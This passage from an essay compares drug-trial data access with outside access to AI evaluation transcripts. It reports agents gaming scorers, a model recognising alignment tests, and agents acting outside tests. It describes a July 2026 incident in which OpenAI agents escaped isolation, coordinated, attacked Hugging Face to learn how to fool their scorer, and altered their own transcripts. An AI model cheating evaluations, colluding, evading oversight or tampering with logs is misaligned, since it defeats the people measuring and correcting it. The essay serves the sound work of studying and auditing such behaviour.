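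Critics also objected to counting events instead of people. A woman who has a heart attack and then an abnormal heart rhythm may appear in two rows of a public table, and adding up the rows would then count her twice. Fraiman and colleagues widened their intervals to allow for this, but they could not remove the duplicates. Choosing which events to include also required judgment, even though the clinicians worked blind.

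With patient-level data, researchers could correct for the double counting. They could also see how soon after the injection each event happened, and whether the excess was concentrated in older people, who had the most to gain from the vaccine. With the case narratives as well, other clinicians could check whether each event belonged on the list. The trials would still be too small to estimate a rare harm precisely, and they would provide little evidence about long-term harms because many people in the placebo groups soon received the vaccine.

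Fraiman and colleagues asked for the release of patient-level data and a formal comparison of harms and benefits, but opponents of vaccination have cited their paper as if it had already made that comparison. The public tables were enough to produce a contested reanalysis. Because the patient-level records were withheld, however, neither Fraiman and colleagues nor their critics could find out how many people the extra events represented.

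## What reading AI evaluation transcripts has changed

Like the public tables from the vaccine trials, an AI score is only a count, so readers cannot tell from it what happened in each case.

Many current evaluations test agents, models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Software called a scaffold gives the model its prompts and tools and keeps it running. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), by Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, explains that besides the prompts, outputs and tool calls, the log of a run can include what the tools returned, timings and a record of the files the agent changed. Dubois and Zorer work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Their co-authors include staff of its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

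### What a pass rate leaves out

Evaluators usually publish a pass rate, the share of runs that the scorer counted as successes. A run can fail for reasons unrelated to the model's ability, for example because a program is missing, the browser crashes or the model refuses. Dubois and colleagues looked into unexpectedly low scores on hacking challenges and found transcripts in which the agent called key steps "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A low score on such a test partly reflects the model's unwillingness to do the task.

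The scorer can be wrong too. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* describes a task from WebArena, which tests agents on websites. An agent had to work out how long a route takes and answered "45 + 8 minutes". The scorer passed it, although the correct answer was 63 minutes. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that many agent benchmarks have faults in their tasks or scoring. Scorers also reject good work. OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix real software bugs, after it found flawed tests in 59.4 per cent of the problems it audited. The audit covered problems that models often failed, so the share across the whole benchmark is probably lower.

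A pass rate also does not show how much effort the successes took. If agents may submit as many answers as they like, a success on the first answer counts the same as one on the fiftieth. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites an AISI hacking test in which a tenfold increase in the amount of text the model could process improved its performance by up to 59 per cent, and performance was still rising at the largest amount tested. Wynne and Ududec (2025), in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, add that a pass rate alone does not indicate how much better the agent would do if someone adapted it to the task.

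An agent can pass a task in a way the evaluator did not intend. *Cheating on AI agent evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, 2025) calls this cheating when the model exploits a gap between what the task should measure and how the evaluator built it, and so invalidates the measurement. This definition applies whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone.

### One set of runs, four scores

In a made-up example, an agent makes 200 runs and the scorer passes 40. A reader of the transcripts finds that the agent exploited the scorer in 12 of the passing runs, and that 6 of the failures happened because the environment was broken.

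| How the evaluator counts | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 40 of 200 | 20% |
| The 12 exploited passes become failures | 28 of 200 | 14% |
| The 6 broken runs are also dropped | 28 of 194 | 14.4% |
| The 12 exploited passes are dropped too, instead of becoming failures | 28 of 182 | 15.4% |

The transcripts do not determine which score is right. An agent that exploited the scorer might have been able to do the task properly, so counting those runs as failures may underestimate its ability. Dropping those runs assumes the agent would have done about as well on them as on the rest, which is doubtful if it mostly cheats on hard tasks. Trial statisticians face a similar choice about patients who leave early. But a reader who has only the published 20 per cent cannot calculate the other scores.

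### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 this choice largely determined the estimate for a leading model. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested on the same scaffold.

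| How METR counted the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. The results on long tasks matter most because they largely determine the task length at which the success rate falls to half. If cheating runs count as successes, the model passes many of the longest tasks, and the estimate is far longer than any task METR tested. Excluding the cheating runs removes all the data on several informative long tasks, which is why the middle estimate has such a wide interval.

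METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. It instead used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Reading the transcripts therefore prevented a badly inflated estimate but did not produce a reliable one. The results were clearer for an earlier model, GPT-5.4. OpenAI reports that METR's estimate for that model fell from roughly 13 hours to about 6 after people reviewed the successes and METR excluded those that came from cheating.

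METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says the review did not lead it to change any conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information. It also says the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

OpenAI gave METR access to one model's raw chain of thought. Reading it can change how evaluators interpret a result even if the score stays the same. Apollo tested whether another model, GPT-5.5, would deliberately do badly when a high score might lead its developer to block its release or remove some of its abilities. The model answered almost everything correctly, which is reassuring. But Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's reasoning that it recognised a test of its alignment in 52 per cent of these runs, and in none of the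 comparison runs. The model might behave differently when it does not suspect a test.

### What two governments found in their own transcripts

CAISI built an AI tool to search transcripts it had collected for other purposes. Staff then checked every success the tool attributed to cheating. Hamin and Edelman give the results as shares of all runs, not of successful runs.

| CAISI's benchmark | Runs that succeeded by cheating (minimum) |
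|---|---|
| Cybench, hacking challenges | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software bugs | 0.3%, adding two kinds of cheating |
| CVE-Bench, known security flaws (internal version) | 4.8% |

These figures are minimums because the tool may have missed cases. At 0.3 per cent, cheating would hardly change a model's score. On CVE-Bench the effect could be significant, especially if few runs succeeded. CAISI found that several models had exploited the same weaknesses in particular tasks, so the benchmark was partly at fault. CAISI's logs also included more runs for some models than for others, so the counts do not rank the models fairly.

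Reading transcripts led CAISI to change its tests. Its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains that CAISI now runs coding evaluations offline and limits internet access in hacking tests. CAISI also rewrote its instructions to models, because some rules were missing and others banned methods that a human expert would reasonably use.

Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successes, which helps explain why AISI's figures look so much worse. In 2026 AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating sometimes tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the number of models at five and the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1 per cent. A setup error made one of AISI's tests impossible to solve, and the model being tested tried so persistently to get around it that it set off a security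 alert.

Asking the models afterwards is not a substitute for reading the transcripts. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time when asked.

A pass rate can also miss actions more serious than cheating. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers during a hacking evaluation in July. AISI then found that agents had acted against real people and organisations outside the test. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical report, which counts 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 attempts. The actions failed, and AISI knows of no harm.

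### Princeton's public logs

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), at Princeton and elsewhere, ran nine models on nine benchmarks for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. They released the transcripts as well as the scores, putting all the logs on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share models and datasets. They then used an AI tool called Docent to search 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks for particular kinds of behaviour and failure.

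In roughly 40 per cent of the failed runs, the agent met at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file.

| Benchmark | Failed runs with an obstacle | Successful runs with an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench, web research | 56% | 2% |
| SciCode, scientific programming | 44% | 28% |
| CORE-Bench, repeating published research | 40% | 11% |

If 40 per cent of the 160 failures in the made-up example had come from broken environments, dropping those runs would raise the corrected score from 14 to almost 21 per cent. But an agent that meets an obstacle would not necessarily have succeeded without it. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that finding out would require fixing each fault and restarting the run from that point. The AssistantBench row is also less striking than it looks, because there the tool flagged an obstacle only if the run had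 ended without a final answer, so flagged runs were almost certain to be failures.

The most important discovery was a data leak in TAU-bench, which tests agents on airline customers' requests. One scaffold in the benchmark's official repository showed the model worked examples, some of which came from the test itself. Kapoor and colleagues had already spent about $1,000 on runs with this scaffold. They dropped all of those results, and they write that they might have published inflated scores if they had not analyzed the logs.

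Researchers who read the transcripts also found that some failures differed greatly in seriousness but got the same score of zero. An agent that declines to answer does no harm, but some agents booked flights with the wrong credit card. On AssistantBench, an instruction not to guess led some models to withhold correct answers they had already found.

### Correcting someone else's score

In these cases evaluators mostly corrected their own results, but public logs also let outsiders correct them. The SWE-bench project keeps logs and transcripts of its leaderboard entries in a public repository. CAISI notes that after users discovered a loophole in the benchmark, other people reviewed old entries to assess how much it had affected the rankings. CAISI had been allowing internet access when it ran this benchmark, and learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they did not. The benchmark's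 documentation did not clearly specify whether to allow it.

The clearest correction of a single score concerns IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model whose developer claimed 81.4 per cent on SWE-bench. Researchers found that the model had copied an existing answer in 24.4 per cent of its runs, and the corrected score was 76.2 per cent. If all of those runs had originally passed and the correction had turned them into failures, the score would have fallen to 57 per cent. So either many of them had failed anyway, or the model could solve many of the same problems without copying.

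Sometimes a transcript casts doubt on a result without providing a corrected number. AgentHarm measures whether agents carry out harmful requests. According to Dubois and colleagues, error messages revealed to the model that it was being tested, and researchers discovered this only after AgentHarm's release. A model that refuses under those conditions might not refuse a real user.

These corrections are useful, but there are few of them, and none is nearly as serious as the dispute over Study 329. If the tasks and the model are public, outsiders can also often repeat a benchmark for far less than the cost of a drug trial. Transcripts matter most when the test is private, the model is not yet on sale or the developer has switched off the model's safeguards for the evaluator.

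### How AI tools read transcripts, and how well

Joanna Le Noury took about a thousand hours to read 93 case report forms. The Princeton logs contain 2.5 billion tokens (words or parts of words). By a rough calculation, one person would need 60 working years to read them, though much of the text probably repeats earlier steps. Reading a sample will not reliably reveal rare behaviour. If a model cheats in 3 of every 1,000 runs, someone who reads 100 randomly chosen runs has about a 74 per cent chance of seeing no cheating.

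Evaluators therefore use language models to do most of the reading. They give a model a transcript, a question and definitions of the possible answers, and ask it to cite the passages that support its choice. To find refusals, Dubois and colleagues first searched for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", but missed refusals that used other words. They then had a model sort transcripts into four categories, from an earnest attempt to a complete refusal, and compared its answers with a researcher's labels on 400 samples. The model scored 0.998 on the F1 measure, where 1 means that it found every refusal and raised no false alarms.

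This is close to the best case, because refusals are fairly easy to recognise. But in the check, the team found agents that had abandoned a task by claiming it could not be solved, and widened its definition of refusal to include them. That choice is debatable because such claims are sometimes true, as AISI's impossible test shows. A reader who sees only the label "refusal" has the same problem as a doctor who saw "emotional lability" in the article on Study 329. Readers who have the transcripts can apply a different definition.

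Kapoor and colleagues checked their tool on harder questions, such as whether an agent had broken an instruction. People agreed with 87 per cent of the flags they examined on one benchmark, 94 per cent on another and 100 per cent on a third. Each check covered between 31 and 49 flags. The researchers did not measure how many cases the tool had missed, which would have meant reading long transcripts it had not flagged.

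False alarms are a particular problem when the behaviour is rare. If a tool finds all 3 cheating runs in 1,000 but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the honest ones, about 10 of its 13 flags will be wrong. It therefore matters that CAISI's staff checked each success by hand. CAISI also got better results when it told the tool the intended solution and compared the judgments of several models.

Dubois and colleagues list other faults. The reading model sometimes starts doing the task in the transcript instead of judging it, or reports passages that are not there. It may also favour text from models similar to itself. They say it is still unclear how much accuracy falls as transcripts get longer, and how best to detect something as abstract as a model's awareness that it is being tested. A newer survey, *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), still lists the validity of such tools' conclusions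 as an unsolved problem.

An ordinary program can reliably count the error messages in a log, but someone has to judge whether a shortcut was legitimate. *Transect* (2026) describes an open-source tool, presented by AISI, with one set of checks that extract information directly from the log and another set that ask a language model. For automated grading in general, *Best Practice* from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to compare the results with human judgments on a representative sample.

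### Who publishes the logs

Full public logs come mainly from academic and community projects that use public benchmarks. The government institutes and METR have published findings from their transcripts, usually with some examples.

| Who ran or hosts the tests | What outsiders can read |
|---|---|
| Princeton's leaderboard | Transcripts of all runs, as a dataset on Hugging Face |
| SWE-bench | Logs and transcripts of leaderboard entries, in a public repository |
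| CAISI, in its search for cheating | Counts by model and benchmark, with short excerpts |
| AISI, in its work on cheating and the July incident | Rates of attempted cheating, and a technical report on the incident |
| METR, for GPT-5.6 Sol | Three estimates and a short description of some cheating |

OpenAI shares reasoning traces privately with selected evaluators. It says METR and Apollo have used them in their evaluations since GPT-5, and outside investigators later read transcripts from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

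Evaluators have reasons to withhold some logs. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), warns that developers may train later models on published test questions, which would make the test useless. Material from tests of hacking or weapons knowledge could also help someone cause harm. CAISI suggests publishing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks and keeping the rest private. An evaluator that cannot release any transcripts can still describe its settings and how it checked for cheating, though outsiders would then have to trust its count of cheating cases.

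## Outside investigators at OpenAI: the Hugging Face transcripts

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into a program through one specified security flaw. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, the company that hosts Princeton's logs, and got into its servers. OpenAI realised about a week later that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly on 21 July.

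Hugging Face could reconstruct what the intruding agents had done on its systems. It counted around 17,600 actions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. But the agents' reasoning was in OpenAI's transcripts, and on 29 July OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders read some of them.

### Six days on the premises

The outside investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes their findings and the terms on which they worked. They had planned one two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in all.

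OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything, whether they worked together, and whether the benchmark had contributed. OpenAI requested the last one, and the other six resembled questions METR had proposed in a blog post the day before. The agreement excluded questions about how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked.

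By the end, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, all with the raw chain of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. They could not search OpenAI's systems, but they could ask for more data. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the internal research model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI said it had closed off that model to its own researchers too.

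METR took no fee, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models because AI agents had to do most of the reading. This use was worth about $400,000, or roughly $300 per transcript. METR could probably have paid for it, since its *Updates* mention about $71 million in commitments raised over the six months to August. But OpenAI also raised the investigators' limit on text processed per minute tenfold and switched off filters that had blocked their work on hacking. An outsider who could pay but lacked OpenAI's goodwill might have got neither of these changes.

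OpenAI could redact any non-public information before publication. Citing intellectual property, it also limited the investigators to thirty direct quotations from the chains of thought. Their private report to the company contained more than a hundred quotations, so they paraphrased some of the others.

### What the transcripts added

The most important finding Wijk and colleagues added was a different motive for the attack. In July, OpenAI had reported that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the benchmark. Wijk and colleagues found that it took the agents only hours after finding each other to work out how to produce the correct answers. Their chains of thought show that they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. As far as the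 investigators know, OpenAI was not running such a check. If the investigators are right, hiding the answers better would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

The evidence for this is good but less clear-cut than some accounts suggest. The investigators had an AI tool classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer, but also 89 as looking for solutions or records of other agents' runs. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for around 60 per cent, and finding solutions or records for roughly 30 per cent. Nobody had time to check these classifications carefully. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, goes too far in writing that the agents were not after the answers.

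The transcripts also show that many of the agents recognised they were doing something wrong, at least in the sense that their reasoning described the attack as outside the task. This rarely changed what they did. One agent decided not to take part. Another proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, but dropped the idea when a third agent objected. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried. Hugging Face could not have learned this from its own servers.

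OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day. Forlini points out that it omits the prompt the agents received. Wijk and colleagues don't reproduce the prompt either, but they say it told each agent to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. Those instructions make it hard to explain the attack as a misunderstanding of the task.

Both reports link the incident to the benchmark's hard or impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets cannot be broken into through the specified flaw, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents with such tasks usually started the search for a way to cheat. OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from the hardest 22 per cent.

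It is hard to tell exactly how much the outside investigators discovered on their own. OpenAI disclosed the message board at a security conference on 5 August, while they were still working, and used their findings in its own report. The investigators also relied on OpenAI staff to explain the data.

### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts it had selected, then about 200 more during the first visit. It had found them by searching for signs of the break-in. Transcripts chosen this way can all be accurate and still leave out most of what happened, just as the published trials of reboxetine left out most of the patients.

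The investigators could test for this because they also had the message board. They took 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators traced only three of them to an agent. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity.

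| Visit | Transcripts available | State of the investigation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | Too uncertain about the data to draw confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 | A better picture of the agents' reasoning, but most of the attack missing |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Nearly all the relevant agents included, and a chronology of their joint projects |

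After the first visit, the investigators had asked for a broader set of data, but said they were willing to publish without it if they could describe the gap. OpenAI chose this faster option. It seems to have changed its mind because of the poor test result. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the main message board during the incident, a rule that the investigators could understand and check. They repeated their test on the larger set and traced 99 of 100 messages to an agent in it, though a few of the matches were only probable.

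The investigators corrected their drafts after reading the new transcripts. They had taken "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, for a stage of some joint project. It was an agent's name, but it usually referred to a successor with a similar name that had organised much of the work. After the second visit, they were still unsure how sophisticated the coordination was. The new set included transcripts from both the senders and the readers of messages, so they could follow an assignment from one agent to the next. They also learned only on the third visit that agents had altered small parts of at least 7 per cent of the transcripts, so even raw logs need checking against other records.

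The Cochrane reviewers had been in a similar position when Roche sent them the first chapters of its study reports, and at first they did not notice that the rest was missing. The message board gave the OpenAI investigators a list against which to check what the company had supplied, like the one IQWiG had demanded from Pfizer. The list was imperfect, since some agents had also communicated elsewhere and many transcripts had gaps. The investigators estimate that they had a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the board.

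The main advantage of this arrangement was speed. OpenAI and the investigators went from an agreement to a published report in four weeks, including two rounds of additional data, while Cochrane needed four and a half years to get and analyse the Tamiflu reports. But anyone can now download those reports, whereas the OpenAI transcripts remain with the company, so sceptics cannot repeat the classification of motives.

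### Scope, time and the last word

Critics of the investigation object first to what OpenAI left out. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but the investigation covered neither period. Virtually all the transcripts came from the last seven of the agreed 18 days. The outside investigators therefore examined the events that a victim had already made public, while the break-in at OpenAI itself is known mainly from the company's account.

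Wijk and colleagues were three people with six days, so they also could not read much of the transcripts themselves. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and found that it tended to describe the agents' behaviour too charitably. They acknowledge that they could not rule out deliberate deception by the model and probably missed some of its errors. They say they could not have done the work in the time available without AI.

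Editorial control is a harder problem. Nearly everything the investigators learned was non-public, so OpenAI's right to redact non-public information covered almost the whole text. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed the structure, emphasis and tone in response. Readers can't compare the drafts to see how these changes affected the text.

METR's main protection was a statement at the front of the report. If OpenAI had removed something important and refused to let the investigators describe the omission, they could have said there that important information was missing. This is a real safeguard because OpenAI could not conceal that an important gap existed, even if it withheld the details. The published statement says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the investigators' conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. The text notes several omissions,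 including some background on how OpenAI had trained and used the main model.

The safeguard depends on the investigators' judgment of what is important, which they admit was under pressure. In a footnote, they explain that METR relies on good working relationships with AI companies, and that they knew a harsh experience might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again. They write that "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stand by their substantive conclusions.

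The investigators deserve credit for disclosing this, since few researchers on industry-funded trials have been as frank about their sponsors. The published text also does not read like a favour to OpenAI, as it describes hundreds of agents attacking another company while recognising that they should not. The admission still matters, mainly because readers cannot see where the investigators may have chosen a milder word or decided not to fight for an example. The investigators do not say which decisions were affected.

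The newsletter Platformer points out that OpenAI had no legal duty to allow any of this. If it had refused, the public would have had only the company's account and Hugging Face's server records. Common Dreams quotes two experts, Arnold and Llerena, who criticize this reliance on consent. They write that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the incident did so at OpenAI's discretion. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and work with groups such as METR. They argue that no existing agency has both the mandate and the expertise.

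### What METR had asked for

METR's blog post of 28 July had described a much more thorough investigation. The table compares METR's requests, as The Decoder summarises them, with what the investigators got.

| METR's requests for a full investigation | Access at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run all the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol for analysis, but no access to the main model |
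| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | Transcripts covering a little over 90% of activity on the main message board in the week of the attack |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope |
| For the deepest investigations, retrain models without parts of the data | Outside the agreed scope |
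| Several weeks or months | Six days on the premises, within a four-week project |

The investigators had good access to transcripts and interviews, the main evidence for what the agents did. They had almost nothing to show why OpenAI's training had produced such agents, or whether the company's planned changes would prevent a repetition. A transcript can contain an agent's reasons for joining an attack, but testing whether those reasons caused its behaviour requires rerunning the model under different conditions.

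METR had allowed for narrower first investigations to establish basic facts quickly, and the work at OpenAI fits that description. It is fair to criticise OpenAI for excluding the remaining questions, but less fair to criticise six days' work for not answering them.

### Reading the unredacted risk report

METR has had a different kind of access at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic writes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and removes some passages before publishing them. METR reads the unredacted version along with other confidential material and publishes a review. This resembles reading the sponsor's study report in a drug trial, whereas the investigators at OpenAI had something closer to the case report forms.

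The first of these, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning that a model would act on its own in ways that later contributed to a disaster. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see material that would be withheld from the public.

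For a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, METR reviewed a version of the report dated 11 February 2026 and then a revision that Anthropic sent on 3 March. METR judged in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the revision, that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though some places needed more analysis. METR published both reviews, each with an appendix on how they differed, so readers can follow how its assessment changed, which they cannot do with the drafts of the OpenAI investigation.

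METR was more critical of another Anthropic report that spring. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR did not find that the risk was high, but it publicly rejected a safety argument from a developer it depended on for access.

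Anthropic did not end the arrangement. METR's list of publications includes reviews of two sections of Anthropic's next risk report, dated 20 October and 5 November 2026. This is one company's response to one critical review, so it is only weak evidence against the fear that companies will shut outsiders out after a single unfavourable finding.

In such reviews, a reviewer can find a weak inference or a missing analysis in the company's argument, but will have trouble noticing an incident that the company never mentions. The investigators at OpenAI were less limited in this way because they had raw transcripts, which can reveal such an incident. However, a risk report can cover a company's models and safeguards as a whole, which 1,300 transcripts from a single week cannot.

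METR combined the two approaches in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies let METR test internal models with access to their chains of thought, and gave it confidential information about how they controlled their agents. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. It wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence it could disclose, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement.

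These terms are an improvement on METR's early work with GPT-4 and Claude, which it did under confidentiality agreements, with no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it had found. METR insisted in *Clarifying METR’s auditing role* that nobody should call those projects audits. By 2026 it could publish criticism, but the companies still controlled which confidential facts it could use to support that criticism.

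### Developments since September

The US Senate also began investigating OpenAI in September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. Senate committees can subpoena documents, which METR cannot, but they would need technical help to understand transcripts millions of tokens long. METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony to the Senate on 30 September about the incident and similar risks across the industry.

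OpenAI has since let outsiders examine one of the subjects that the July agreement excluded. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal system for detecting misbehaviour by its agents. The testers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, found new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had spent three weeks on a similar test at Anthropic in March.

This test covered OpenAI's current defences and did not re-examine the summer's transcripts. METR's list of publications up to 5 November includes no new investigation of the message boards in May or the break-in at OpenAI after 13 July. But the list omits the August investigation, so OpenAI may have allowed further work that is not on it.

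## Which trial routes could work for AI logs

OpenAI could have refused to give the outside investigators access. Drug companies could often refuse too, until someone with power over them wanted the data. Outsiders obtained trial data by five main routes, and the route largely determined what they received and how long they waited. The last column of the table gives the nearest AI arrangement to each route.

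| Route | Who had leverage | What came out | How long it took | Who could refuse | Nearest AI arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public pressure (Tamiflu) | Reviewers, a medical journal and the press | 107 study reports, open to anyone | Four years from the first request to Roche's delivery | The companies | OpenAI's invitation to outside investigators after the Hugging Face attack |
| Reimbursement (reboxetine) | The institute advising Germany's health insurers | Most of the missing study reports, for the assessors | About five months after the preliminary report | Pfizer, at the price of a "no proof of benefit" finding | Proposals to require audits in government purchasing |
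| Court settlement (Study 329) | New York's attorney general | Study reports, posted online | Settlement within the year; most appendices eight years later | GSK, for the case report forms | California's lawsuit against OpenAI |
| Regulator's publication (EMA) | The agency that assesses the drug | Study reports on new drugs | Due 120 days after the agency's opinion; over three years for early requesters | The agency; companies can propose redactions or sue | Developers' reports to the EU's AI Office |
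| Application (YODA, Vivli) | Mostly the companies, which list trials voluntarily | Patient-level data, for approved researchers | Usually months; almost 17 in one case | Reviewers and, on some platforms, the company | Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI |

Public pressure has worked much faster on OpenAI than on Roche. But a company under pressure still decides how much to release. Roche first sent only the opening chapters of its reports, and OpenAI kept the May message boards out of the agreed scope. Public pressure also depends on a scandal, which most AI tests will never cause.

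Courts may become a route to AI logs. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI and called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A settlement could require OpenAI to publish logs of those incidents, though nobody yet knows whether the state will ask for that. If it does, it should name each kind of document it wants, because GSK posted the reports of Study 329 without their appendices and nobody acted on the omission for years.

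A large customer could play the role that IQWiG played for reboxetine. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments require audits when they buy AI. IQWiG did not have to prove that reboxetine failed, and a purchasing office could likewise treat a safety claim as unproven until an auditor had read the logs. The office would have less leverage than Germany had, though, if it badly wanted the model and had few alternatives.

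### No approval to withhold

The EMA has study reports to publish because companies must submit their evidence to it before they can sell a drug. Neither the EU nor California requires AI developers to get approval before releasing a model, so no official there can delay a release until the developer's submission is complete.

The EU's AI Act still gives a regulator considerable power to see logs. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and document the results. The European Commission can request this documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. If that is not enough, its AI Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access to the model through an interface or to its source code. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers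 that refuse these requests. It can also ask them to restrict or withdraw a model, but by then people are already using it.

The Act does not itself require outside evaluators, but the Code of Practice does, and developers can sign it as a way of showing that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model that could cause large-scale harm, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or they have searched for an evaluator and found none. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without saying what that means in practice. The Code does treat at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about a week in 2025.

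Signatories also send the AI Office a report on each model. It must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the Office asks. Random selection stops a developer from picking flattering samples, but five is very few. On one of CAISI's benchmarks, at least 4.8 per cent of runs succeeded by cheating. At that rate, there is a 78 per cent chance that five random transcripts would include no such run. The Code asks developers to publish only a summary, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks.

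California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. The largest developers must publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, how much outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require them to commission an audit. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can and keep the unredacted text for five years. New York amended its RAISE Act to follow much the same model.

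The EU's rules could therefore leave officials knowing far more than the public, just as the FDA knew far more about Study 329. The EMA fixed this problem for new drugs only by choosing to publish what it held, and the AI Office has no comparable policy for logs.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same. Both companies then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Since then, one company has made more progress on these commitments than the other.

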